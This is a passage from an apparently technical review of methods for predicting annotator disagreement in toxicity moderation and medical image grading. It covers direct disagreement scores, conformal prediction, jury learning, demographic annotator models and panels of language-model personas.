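Whether the direct score is the better trigger depends on what happens to inputs that are not flagged. In the medical application, a doctor grades every patient, and a flagged patient gets a second opinion. If all doctors would agree, a second opinion adds nothing, so a score of 0 is right. But a platform may use the score to choose which comments to handle automatically. Suppose "See you tomorrow" is friendly in half of the threads where it appears and a threat in the other half, and moderators who read the thread always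 agree. The direct score is 0, but a classifier that receives only the comment will be wrong half the time. The platform needs a human to read the thread, which the classifier's uncertainty would show but the direct score would not.

### Testing the methods on doctors' grades

Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist promptly. Doctors disagreed about whether the grade was at least 3 for more than 20% of the images.

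The direct models predicted whether disagreement was high or low, because early attempts to predict the disagreement score itself performed poorly. For pairwise disagreement, high meant above 0.3. Few photographs had more than three grades, so a single dissenting grade was usually enough to exceed 0.3, and the model was in effect predicting whether any of the doctors would disagree.

Only photographs with at least two grades have a disagreement score, and there were too few of them to train a large image model from scratch. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained the large model to predict grades on all the photographs, then trained a small network on its internal features to predict disagreement. They gave the strongest classifier-based model a similar small network and calibrated its probabilities.

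| Test | Best classifier-based model | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| High pairwise disagreement (AUROC) | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| High variance (AUROC) | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| High entropy (AUROC) | 0.755 | 0.772 |
| Majority grade differs from the agreed diagnosis (AUROC) | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| Ranking by distance from the agreed diagnosis (rank correlation) | 0.660 | 0.682 |

The direct models were better on every test, though mostly by a small margin. Improving the classifier-based model raised its AUROC for pairwise disagreement from 0.734 to 0.766, a gain about twice the remaining gap to the direct model. A team that already has a classifier could therefore gain more by retraining the classifier's last layers on examples with several labels than by switching to direct prediction.

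The direct models also had an advantage unrelated to the theorem, since they learned the high-or-low distinction used in the test, while the classifiers learned a distribution over five grades. When Raghu and colleagues trained a direct model on softer targets, its AUROC fell to 0.763, slightly below that of the best classifier. But this advantage cannot explain the whole result. A direct model trained on variance scored 0.773 on the test of pairwise disagreement, and one trained on pairwise disagreement scored 0.733 on the variance test. Both beat the best classifier without training on the distinction in the test.

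The last two rows of the table come from a separate set of photographs with a more reliable standard. Each photograph had many grades, usually more than ten and often from specialists, and a diagnosis that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. A second opinion is useful if a more careful diagnosis would change the result, and disagreement between doctors is only a proxy for that. All four direct models that Raghu and colleagues tested were better than all four classifier-based ones at predicting when the majority grade would differ from the agreed diagnosis, with AUROCs of 0.798 to 0.810 against 0.779 to 0.790. The lead was smaller for the decision about whether to refer the patient, at 0.859 to 0.862 against 0.842 to 0.855.

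For the ranking test, Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance between the doctors' grades for each photograph and the agreed diagnosis. If four doctors give grades of 1, 1, 2 and 3 and the agreed grade is 1, the average distance is 0.75. The researchers then recalculated the distance using only a few doctors' grades per photograph and compared the resulting ranking with the one based on all the grades. The rank correlation was 0.641 with four doctors, 0.676 with five and 0.728 with six. The direct models scored between 0.665 and 0.682, so their rankings were about as accurate as those from five doctors' grades, while the classifiers' rankings were about as accurate as those from four.

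The comparison somewhat favors the doctors, because their rankings used the agreed diagnosis and a sample of the same grades that set the standard, while a model had only the photograph. The result applies to sorting cases by difficulty and does not mean that a model could diagnose the disease as well as five doctors.

### When annotators and the model have the same information

The theorem matters less in text moderation. Annotators often see only an isolated comment, as the model does, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues note that few toxicity datasets include the earlier comments. If annotators see nothing that the model doesn't, each input has only one label distribution, so averaging changes nothing and the direct and classifier-based scores are equal in theory.

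In the theorem, hidden information means facts about the input that every annotator can see and that shift the whole label distribution, as a medical history does. Annotators' own values and experiences don't count as hidden information. If one annotator finds a joke insulting because of her own experience and another does not, that difference is part of the disagreement that both methods are meant to predict.

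The size of the bias also depends on the score. Villate-Castillo and colleagues use 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is linear on either side of an even split. If the share of "toxic" votes would be 0.6 in one context and 0.9 in another, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The average share, 0.75, also gives a score of 0.5, so using it does not overestimate disagreement. Hidden context biases this score only if it changes the majority label.

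Raghu and colleagues report one experiment with no hidden information. They took small images of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and blurred them to four degrees. They then drew three simulated labels for each image. Labels for sharp images were always correct, and the chance of a correct label fell to 92%, 68% and then 52% as the blur increased. The task was to predict whether the three labels would disagree. On the house numbers, the direct model had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.758 for the classifier. On the other images, the direct model had 0.853 and the classifier 0.791.

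These gaps are much larger than those in the medical study, so direct prediction can help even where the theorem gives no reason to expect it. A likely explanation is that the direct task was easier. The chance of disagreement depended only on the blur, and was about 22%, 68% and 85% for the three blurred levels, so a model could do well without recognising any digits. If the four levels were equally common, a model given the exact blur level would have an AUROC of about 0.88, which the direct model reached on house numbers. The classifier, by contrast, had to learn what each image showed and assign accurate probabilities to the wrong answers. Raghu and colleagues found that the two kinds of model relied on different features of the images.

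The same advantage should appear in text only if disagreement depends on something simpler than the labels do. In Gurari and Grauman's data it partly did, since the first two words of a question helped predict disagreement. Evidence from annotated texts is less encouraging. Of the six surface features Nakamura and colleagues tested, including length, rare words and typing errors, only length was associated with disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more on longer texts. The researchers suspect that a predictor must account for where the boundaries between a task's categories lie. If so, a model trained to predict disagreement about toxicity would probably not transfer to another labelling task.

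Zhang and Çöltekin note that few studies explicitly predict disagreement from text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) did so by training the language model BERT to predict the variance of annotators' labels. The predictions correlated with the actual variance at 0.47, about as well as those from models trained to predict each annotator's label separately.

*Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending disputed posts to panels of moderators, cites Raghu and colleagues as having proved that direct prediction is more accurate. That claim is too strong for moderation, where the condition about hidden information often fails. *Venire* gives a better practical reason to choose direct prediction: it doesn't need a record of who gave which label, and many datasets lack one. But direct prediction needs several labels for every training example, whereas a model of individual annotators can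 learn from examples with one label each.

### Combining toxicity and disagreement predictions

A disagreement score is the same whether 30% or 70% of annotators call a comment toxic, so a platform also needs a prediction of toxicity. Villate-Castillo and colleagues predict toxicity and disagreement together.

The system by Villate-Castillo and colleagues uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to convert each comment into a list of numbers that feeds two output layers. One layer learns from majority labels to estimate the probability that the comment is toxic, and the other estimates the disagreement score. Because both tasks train DistilBERT, features that help with one can also help with the other. The researchers used comments with at least ten annotators each and trained the system on 315,685 of them.

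#### How conformal prediction works

Neither output indicates how reliable it is, so the system uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of labels or a range of values with a chosen probability of containing the right one. The developer sets aside a calibration set of labelled comments that the model has not trained on and measures the model's error on each comment. For the toxicity output, the error is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.

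Suppose the developer has 99 calibration comments and wants the set of labels to contain the correct one 90% of the time. She sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If a new comment comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the others, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the cut-off. She doesn't know the new comment's correct label, so she tests each possible label and keeps those whose error is within the cut-off.

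If the cut-off is 0.6, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.4. For a comment with a toxicity probability of 0.8, it keeps only "toxic". For one with a probability of 0.55, it keeps both labels because "not toxic" has a probability of 0.45. When both labels remain, the system sends the comment to a moderator.

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all comments. If toxic comments are rare, most of the mistakes could fall on them, so Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tested a version with separate cut-offs for toxic and harmless comments. The guarantee fails if new comments differ from the calibration set, for example because insults have changed.

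This trigger also depends on the classifier being fairly inaccurate. With two labels, an error above 0.5 means the classifier preferred the wrong one. If it is wrong on well under 10% of the calibration comments, the 90% cut-off is below 0.5. A label then needs a probability above 0.5 to stay in the set. Two labels cannot both meet that threshold, so this trigger never sends a comment to review. A platform with a good classifier would have to require more than 90% certainty for the trigger to work.

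The simplest version for disagreement scores uses the gap between the predicted and actual score as the error. If the 90% cut-off is 0.32, the range extends 0.32 on either side of each prediction, so a predicted score of 0.40 has a range from 0.08 to 0.72.

#### The limit on disagreement

The system also sends a comment to review if the upper end of its range exceeds the moderators' limit for disagreement. With a limit of 0.60, a comment with a range from 0.08 to 0.72 goes to review, although its predicted score is only 0.40. Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe the range in one passage as "larger than" the limit, which could refer to its width, but their experiments use its upper end.

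The interval's width reflects how unsure the model is about the score, while its upper end also rises with the score itself. In the simplest version, every comment has the same margin, so a limit on width would flag either all comments or none. The upper end is the predicted score plus that margin, so it ranks comments in the same order as the predictions, and a limit of 0.60 on the upper end flags the same comments as a limit of 0.28 on the prediction. Conformal prediction gives the margin a statistical meaning here, but does not make the system any better at telling disputed comments from clear ones.

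Other versions give each comment its own margin. One of them, which used a second model to estimate the error on each comment, made the flags worse. The average range, already wide at about 0.63 with the simplest version, grew to about 0.73, and the false alarm rate rose from about 56% to 65%.

#### Results

Training the two outputs together helped slightly. The toxicity classifier's F1 score rose from 0.716 for a separate model to 0.725 for the best joint model. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are flagged. The average error in the disagreement score fell from 0.169 to 0.166 in the most accurate version. For comparison, one vote in a panel of ten changes the score by 0.2. Two measures of calibration also improved slightly in this version, but a more common one worsened from 0.096 to 0.12. A joint model needs one encoder instead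 of two, so it takes less compute to run, which may be the better reason to use it.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues judge the review process with two main measures. The first is Kivlichan and colleagues' review efficiency, calculated on the comments that the toxicity output flags. The second, which they call CARE, is the share of ambiguous comments that the disagreement output flags, where "ambiguous" means only that the annotators' disagreement score reached the limit. They combine the two into a "Review F1", calculated as 2 × efficiency × CARE / (efficiency + CARE).

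The joint model had a Review F1 of 0.553, compared with 0.551 for two separate models, but this doesn't show which is better at predicting disagreement. Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the limit to give both a CARE of 0.85, so the scores differ only because review efficiency was 0.4105 for the joint model and 0.4076 for the separate models. That difference comes entirely from the toxicity output. Review F1 also ignores false alarms from the disagreement output, so a system could raise its score by sending more clear comments to moderators.

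Those false alarms, which are reported separately, are frequent. While catching 85% of the ambiguous comments, the joint model also flagged 56.2% of the others, and the separate models flagged 56.4%. Another method caught 95% of the ambiguous comments with a false alarm rate of 43%. But its ranges contained the true disagreement score only 79% of the time instead of the intended 90%, and its flags correlated only weakly with disagreement (0.20).

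The case for a separate disagreement output is stronger when the alternative is the toxicity classifier's own uncertainty. Villate-Castillo and colleagues found that flags from the disagreement output had a correlation of about 0.46 with annotator disagreement, compared with about 0.28 for flags from a toxicity classifier trained alone, which could catch at most about 45% of the ambiguous comments. But that classifier was trained on majority labels. Repeating Raghu and colleagues' comparison would require a classifier trained on the share of "toxic" votes, with the disagreement score calculated from its output. The study did not include one, so its results show the value of training on the full set of votes, but not whether predicting disagreement directly is the best way to use them.

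They also tested the system on a fairly balanced mix of toxic and harmless comments. Harmless, undisputed comments are far more common on most platforms, so a false alarm rate of 56% would give moderators many unambiguous comments to read. If 100 of every 1,000 comments were ambiguous and the same rates applied, the disagreement output would flag 85 of them along with 506 unambiguous ones. Moderators would have to read 591 comments, and about one in seven would be ambiguous.

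## The case for predicting who would disagree

A moderator can use a disagreement score to tell that people will split over a comment, but not who will be on each side. Suppose three of ten annotators call a joke about a footballer's haircut toxic, and three of ten say the same about a joke about deaf people. The three who object to the haircut joke have nothing obvious in common, while the three who object to the other are the only deaf people on the panel. Both comments have a toxicity of 0.3 and a disagreement score of 0.60, so a system that predicts only those two numbers would treat them alike, although a moderator probably should not.

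Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the people a comment targets deserve special attention because they would suffer the harm and are likely to know more about it. They usually lose a majority vote because they are often a small part of the annotator pool. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practices, makes the same complaint about toxicity and safety labels. The cost rule can also give opposite answers for all users and for the targeted group, and a platform will notice only if it can predict how both would vote.

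Another argument is that individuals may be more consistent than panels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran describe two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. If most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other does not, the majority labels differ, and a classifier is trained on contradictory examples. A model that learns each annotator's habits can predict how the same people would label both sentences.

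### One classifier for each annotator

An early version of this idea appears in *Exploiting ‘Subjective’ Annotations* (Reidsma and op den Akker, 2008), which used labels for utterances beginning with "yeah" in recorded design meetings. Three annotators had decided whether each speaker was only signalling attention, giving an assessment, giving information or doing something else. The annotators often disagreed, with pairwise alphas between 0.36 and 0.45.

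Reidsma and op den Akker trained a separate classifier on each of three annotators' labels. Each classifier correctly predicted about 66% to 69% of new labels from its own annotator, but only 48% to 64% of labels from the other two. Random carelessness would not produce this drop, so some of the disagreement was probably systematic. However, the annotators mostly labelled different utterances, so differences in the material may explain part of the drop.

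They then built a voting classifier that gives a label only if all three classifiers agree and otherwise answers "unknown". When it gave a label, it was right more often than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. Its precision on the four labels was 71%, 73%, 60% and 86%, compared with 69%, 66%, 50% and 80% for the single classifier. But it labelled only 43% of all utterances correctly, compared with 67% for the single classifier, which implies it gave a label roughly 60% of the time.

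The comparison is therefore between classifiers with different coverage, and the single classifier might have been just as precise if it had abstained on the 40% of utterances it was least sure about. For "unknown" to indicate human disagreement, the classifiers would also have to agree on the same utterances as the annotators, and Reidsma and op den Akker left open whether they did.

### Variance across predicted annotators

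Davani and colleagues tested a more efficient design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. Separate models for each annotator predicted the majority label less well than an ordinary classifier, with an F1 score of 53.5 against 57.3, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. The researchers therefore used one shared language model with 18 outputs. The shared part learns from every label, and each output learns how one annotator labels posts. This raised the F1 score to 59.5 and took only about 9% longer to train than the ordinary classifier.

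Each of the 18 outputs predicts whether a new post is hate speech. The variance of these predictions is the share that are "hate" multiplied by the share that are not, so it ranges from 0 to 0.25. In one post, the writer said that traitors deserve to be shot. A third of its annotators had called this hate speech, and 7 of the 18 outputs predicted that label, which gives a variance of 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.24. Davani and colleagues suggest that a platform could make no automatic decision on high-variance posts, or send them to moderators.

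They compared the variance across predicted annotators with two standard uncertainty estimates from the ordinary classifier: the probability it gave to its answer, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. The variance across predicted annotators correlated better with actual disagreement on the Gab posts. It also did better for six emotions in Reddit comments, except for joy when the data included annotators with few labels.

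But both standard estimates came from a classifier trained on majority labels, not on how annotators split. Predicting disagreement directly worked about as well as predicting each annotator's vote on the same posts, so predicting individual votes has no clear advantage if a platform wants only a disagreement score. The reason to predict them is to see whose predicted votes produced the score.

The variance also helped find errors. It averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it did not. Some high-variance posts were not contested, though. Every annotator who read "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it hate speech, but only 8 of the 18 outputs matched that label, so the variance was close to its maximum. A moderator should still see that post because the model misclassified it.

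### Choosing whose votes count

A vote among all available annotators still gives the most weight to whichever groups are most common in the pool. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose the voters instead. It uses 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 annotators rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most annotators rated about 20 comments each and answered questions about themselves, including their gender, race and politics.

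Their model predicts how any one of these annotators would rate a new comment. It uses the text, the annotator's identity and the groups that the annotator belongs to. The operator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person "jury", for example four Black women and eight people of any background. The system draws matching annotators from the pool, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times with different jurors, and the verdict is "toxic" if the median of the 100 averages is at least 1.

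Suppose the model predicts that half of deaf annotators would rate the joke about deaf people 1, the other half would rate it 3, and everyone else would rate it 0.7. On a jury with two deaf members, the other ten ratings add up to 7. The two deaf jurors add 2, 4 or 6, so the jury's average is 0.75, 0.92 or 1.08, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The median is 0.92, so the verdict is "not toxic", but a quarter of the juries would say "toxic".

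| Deaf jurors out of 12 | Median jury rating | Verdict | Juries that would say "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | Not toxic | 25% |
| 3 | 1.03 | Toxic | 50% |
| 4 | 1.13 | Toxic | 69% |
| 6 | 1.35 | Toxic | 98% |

Giving one more seat to a deaf juror reverses the verdict. But with three deaf jurors, the juries split evenly, so the verdict depends on which 100 juries the system draws. Gordon and colleagues' system reports the split and can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. A platform could escalate comments where the juries are closely split or where changing one or two seats would reverse the verdict.

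The split between juries measures how stable the verdict is, but juries can reach the same verdict even when the members of each jury disagree. With six deaf jurors, 98% of juries would call the joke toxic, even though half the people on every jury would rate it below 1. An operator who wants to escalate contested comments therefore also needs to look at the individual predicted votes.

Gordon and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual ratings for individual annotators. It was 0.90 for a standard classifier, 0.81 for a version of their model given only the groups each annotator belonged to, and 0.61 for the full model, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others. Its error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full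 model.

A model's confidence can also misrepresent how accurately it predicts a group's labels. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, examined 11 models and found that some predicted labels from minority groups accurately but with low confidence. If a platform used such a model and sent its low-confidence predictions to moderators, they would review many comments that the model had already labelled as those groups would.

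To find out which juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed juries from 16 of them. The share of non-White people in these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original annotations. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Two random annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments where the decision changed, compared with 37.2% on the others. The choice of jury therefore seems to matter most for divisive comments, although some decisions may have changed because the jury system uses a different model.

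### Comments on which the targeted group differs from the majority

Jury learning requires an operator who knows which people a comment targets. Fleisig and colleagues automate this step. One model identifies the targeted group, and another predicts how a given annotator would rate the comment. The second model takes as input the text and a written description of the annotator, including demographic details and survey answers, such as whether the person has seen toxic content online. Together, the models can predict how annotators from the targeted group would rate a comment. Fleisig and colleagues propose sending a comment to human moderators if that group's opinion differs from the majority's.

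They used the same toxicity dataset as Gordon and colleagues. Their baseline model read only the text and learned from average ratings. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual values.

| What the model predicts | Text only | With annotator descriptions | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance among a comment's annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
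| Average rating from the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

The 33% improvement is weaker evidence for a trigger than it seems. A model that reads only the text gives all of a comment's annotators the same rating, so the variance of its predictions is presumably always zero. Almost any model that predicted some disagreement could beat that. The comparison did not include a model trained directly on variance, which would have been a harder test. The better model also had descriptions of the five people who had rated each comment. A platform has no such panel for a new comment, so it would have to decide whose ratings to predict.

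The proposed rule for sending comments to moderators also needs testing, because Fleisig and colleagues measured only how accurate the predictions were. Suppose the system predicts an average rating of 1.4 from the targeted group and 0.8 from everyone. The 0.6 gap is about as large as the average error in the group's predicted rating, so a platform that acted on gaps this small would probably get many false alarms. The system must also identify the right group. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%.

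### Too few labels from each person

Learning a person's habits requires labels from that person, and most annotators provide few. In the Reddit data on emotions, some of the 82 annotators labelled fewer than 100 comments. Davani and colleagues' model predicted the majority label better than an ordinary classifier for only two of the six emotions. It did better for four when they kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

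Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one output for each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up this kind of clustering. Gordon and colleagues' model instead predicts each annotator's ratings partly from data on people with similar ratings and backgrounds. It reached its error of 0.61 with only about 20 labels from most people, so sparse data is a bigger problem for models with a separate output per annotator than for individual prediction in general. But sharing information can make an unusual person's predicted ratings too similar to everyone else's, and Gordon and colleagues warn that small groups are most at risk.

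### Whether demographic details help

A platform with few labels from each person could try to predict people's votes from details such as age, race and gender. Researchers disagree about whether this works. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) gave a toxicity model parts that learned separately for each demographic group, and found no significant improvement. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Women might rate a set of comments as slightly more toxic on average than men do, but many women would still give lower ratings than the typical man.

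Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a larger test with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. The five tasks were to rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's label from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), identification number, or both.

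When the model had already seen other labels from the same annotators, demographic details improved its predictions, but annotators' ID numbers improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the ID numbers alone. For annotators the model had not seen, demographic details were almost useless. The earlier gains had come mainly from people with unusual profiles. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic man in his early forties with a doctorate, his profile identifies him as well as an ID number would, so the model can learn his labeling habits without learning anything about Hispanic men in general.

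Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) found the opposite in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that single attributes reveal little and that a model needs richer combinations, including politics and sexuality. Their method learns similar representations for people who tend to give the same labels. Its F1 scores were 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. They suggest that the 2023 study found no benefit because its model also had separate outputs and too few labels to train them.

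That plausibly explains the 2023 result, but not the 2025 one. Zhang and Çöltekin tested their model on new texts but not on new annotators. At most one of the 2,263 annotators in their hate speech test was absent from the training data. Richer profiles are also more likely to be unique, so the model may have been recognising individuals. They did not compare it with a model given annotator ID numbers, which would have helped settle the question.

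Fleisig and colleagues' results have the same weakness, since fewer than 9% of the profiles in their data belonged to more than one person. But one of their experiments suggests that part of the improvement is real. Three details alone (race, social media use and whether the annotator considered toxic posts a problem) reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.79, about half of the total improvement. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of answers, so this gain probably did not come from recognising individuals. The gain was also not purely demographic, since race alone left the error at 0.88, while the opinion about toxic posts alone reduced it to 0.87.

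The effect also depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic attributes do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether two words have similar meanings. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effects are strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts. An average over thousands of ordinary texts could hide a large effect on those posts, which are the ones Fleisig and colleagues want to escalate.

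The most useful test would therefore be to predict how new members of a targeted group rate comments about that group. The 2025 study tested new people, but on general collections of text. Fleisig and colleagues tested comments about the annotators' own groups, but divided their data by comment, so most annotators had probably also rated comments in the training set. Without better evidence, a platform should treat a predicted jury as a sample of the people who labelled its data, not of the groups they belong to. If the opinions of other group members matter to a decision, the platform should collect labels from them.

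### Differences within groups, and privacy

Members of a targeted group often disagree with one another, and a single predicted "group opinion" would hide this. Gordon and colleagues avoid this by predicting each juror's rating and displaying it alongside those of the rest of the group. Fleisig and colleagues predict the variance within the targeted group and recommend particular care with comments on which its members disagree. Differences other than group membership may matter too. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, studied 170 people and found links between hate speech judgements and annotators' age and personality.

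Operators can also choose juries badly or in bad faith. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. This would make a biased choice easier to spot but would not prevent it.

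The information that improves predictions can also make people's privacy harder to protect. A model of how someone judges hate speech may reveal their politics or prejudices, and a detailed profile could identify them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking fewer and less intrusive questions. Their three-question version was as accurate as one that used all the demographic details, but its error was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the version with full profiles. If much of the remaining improvement comes from recognising individuals, a platform can get it only by storing enough information to identify them.

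## The case for using disagreement among language models

Many platforms lack the human labels needed to predict disagreement because only one moderator looked at each comment. But language models can label comments cheaply, so a platform can collect five or fifty labels for each one. If models disagreed about the same comments as people do, the platform could use the spread of their labels to decide which comments to escalate, without first paying a panel of annotators.

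Disagreement among models may not match disagreement among people. Suppose seven in ten people would call the Wikipedia comment about deleting half an article an attack, and several models all estimate that share correctly. If asked for a verdict, each model should return "attack", because that is the most likely label. The models then agree about a comment that divides people seven to three. They would disagree only if they estimated the share differently or applied different standards. Disagreement among their verdicts is therefore a sign that a comment lies near the line between two labels, which is related to human disagreement but not the same.

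### Four sources of spread

The simplest way to get a spread of verdicts is to ask one model the same question many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its verdict can change between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

An operator can instead ask the model for a number, such as its confidence in its own verdict or its estimate of how many people would say "attack".

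The operator can also assign personas, telling one copy of a model to judge as a moderator who worries about harassment and another as one who worries about censorship. Finally, the operator can give identical instructions to models from different developers. These models differ in their training, although much of their training text probably overlaps.

### Five personas and their reasons

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) built a panel of five agents from one small model, GPT-5.4-Nano. The agents' prompts emphasised preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and following the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

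A separate model then converted each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers measured how similar these lists were for all ten pairs of agents and averaged the results. They counted the justifications as similar if the average was at least 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five agents gave the same one. Combining the two criteria gives four possible states.

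When agents give similar reasons and reach the same verdict ("convergent agreement"), Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating the decision. When agents reach the same verdict for different reasons ("divergent agreement"), the verdict seems stable across perspectives. When both reasons and verdicts differ ("divergent disagreement"), the cause may be missing context, ambiguity or noise. Wawer and Chudziak most want to escalate "convergent disagreement", in which agents give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. In one such case, a comment accused an unnamed group of "destroying everything we built". The agents identified the same degrading language and political context, but the harm and community agents voted to remove the comment, while the free-expression and legal agents voted to keep it.

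They tested the scheme on 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset, each rated by several people. The table shows the number of comments in each state and their average human disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' verdicts | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | 41 comments, 0.59 | 197 comments, 0.34 |
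| Three-to-two split | 127 comments, 0.81 | 635 comments, 0.73 |

Human disagreement was highest for convergent disagreement, as predicted, but it varied much more with whether the agents' verdicts matched than with whether their reasons did. It averaged 0.74 when the agents split and 0.38 when they agreed. Among split panels, it was only 0.08 higher when the reasons were similar than when they differed. Convergent agreement, supposedly the safest state to automate, also had more human disagreement than divergent agreement, although it contained only 41 comments.

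The main test was to find the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement.

| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten samples from one agent | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the five verdicts | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the meanings of ten samples | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Dissimilarity of the five justifications | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four-state scheme | 0.72 | 0.59 |
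| Classifier trained on 200 labelled comments | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The vote was at a disadvantage because five agents can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and 762 of the 1,000 comments had a 3–2 split. About 250 comments counted as having high human disagreement. Even if all of them were among the 762, they would tie with 512 other comments, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. The vote's best possible score was therefore (238 + 512/2)/750 = 0.66, which it achieved. The reasons helped because they could be used to rank the tied comments. Asking each agent for a severity rating instead of a yes-or-no verdict might have done the same, but Wawer and Chudziak did not test this.

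Across both rows of the first table, human disagreement averaged 0.76 for comments with similar reasons and 0.64 for comments with different reasons. Yet the study also reports that human disagreement rises as the reasons become less similar, with a correlation of 0.38. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the relationship reverses somewhere near the threshold.

The trained classifier is also not the strongest alternative. It learned from 200 human-labeled comments, but its inputs were the panel's votes, confidence and similarity scores instead of the text, so it needs the same five model calls per comment as the four-state scheme. The experiment leaves open whether a small model trained on the text would do better.

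Wawer and Chudziak did not measure how much their results vary between runs of the same panel. Each run would produce new justifications and could move comments between states. With about 250 positive cases, random sampling of comments alone gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the lead over the dissimilarity score is modest even before accounting for variation between runs. Two other base models gave similar F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.58, which is some evidence that the result is not specific to one model.

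The scheme's advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, so the gain depends on the personas. If a panel splits three to two on 76% of comments, the splits probably reflect the personas' opposing instructions as well as anything in the comments.

### Personas compared with different developers

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied how to label tutors' strategies in transcripts of tutoring sessions. In a preliminary test, they gave models profiles of individual experts, including their writing and doctoral dissertations, and told the models to label as those experts would. The labels barely changed from one expert persona to another. They varied much more between models from different developers than between models from the same developer, so the main experiment used six models from six developers.

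The two studies are compatible because Wawer and Chudziak told their agents to favour conflicting values, while He and colleagues asked models to imitate experts doing the same job. Personas seem to disagree when their instructions conflict. An operator could use such a panel to check whether a decision depends on a particular value, such as free expression, but should not use the size of the split to estimate how many people would object.

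Disagreement between models from different developers helped find difficult cases. In a study by He and colleagues, three models labelled 825 utterances that two experts had also labelled. The models' majority vote was less accurate when they disagreed more. However, accuracy was measured against the label the experts had agreed on, so this is evidence about difficulty and not about human disagreement.

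Much of the models' disagreement seems to have come from unclear rules. The experts labelled some of the utterances the models disagreed on and explained their choices, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling rules. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time when they followed the new rules, compared with 57.8% when they followed rules the experts had refined by hand over six months. For the third of labels with the most disagreement, the F1 score rose from 0.295 under the earliest rules to 0.568 under the new ones, while for the third with the least it rose only from 0.660 to 0.727.

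The experts each spent about three hours on this task, but they had already spent months learning the material, so the method may save less time in a new project. The study also covers only one project and two experts. Even so, it suggests that a platform should check whether its policy is unclear before treating disagreement between models as a dispute about values.

### Texts that divide both models and people

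Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence that models disagree among themselves on the same texts that people disagree on. They had 13 models and three doctoral students separately complete 14 coding tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a passage concerns taxes or contains moral rhetoric, using the same written rules. Each task had 100 texts.

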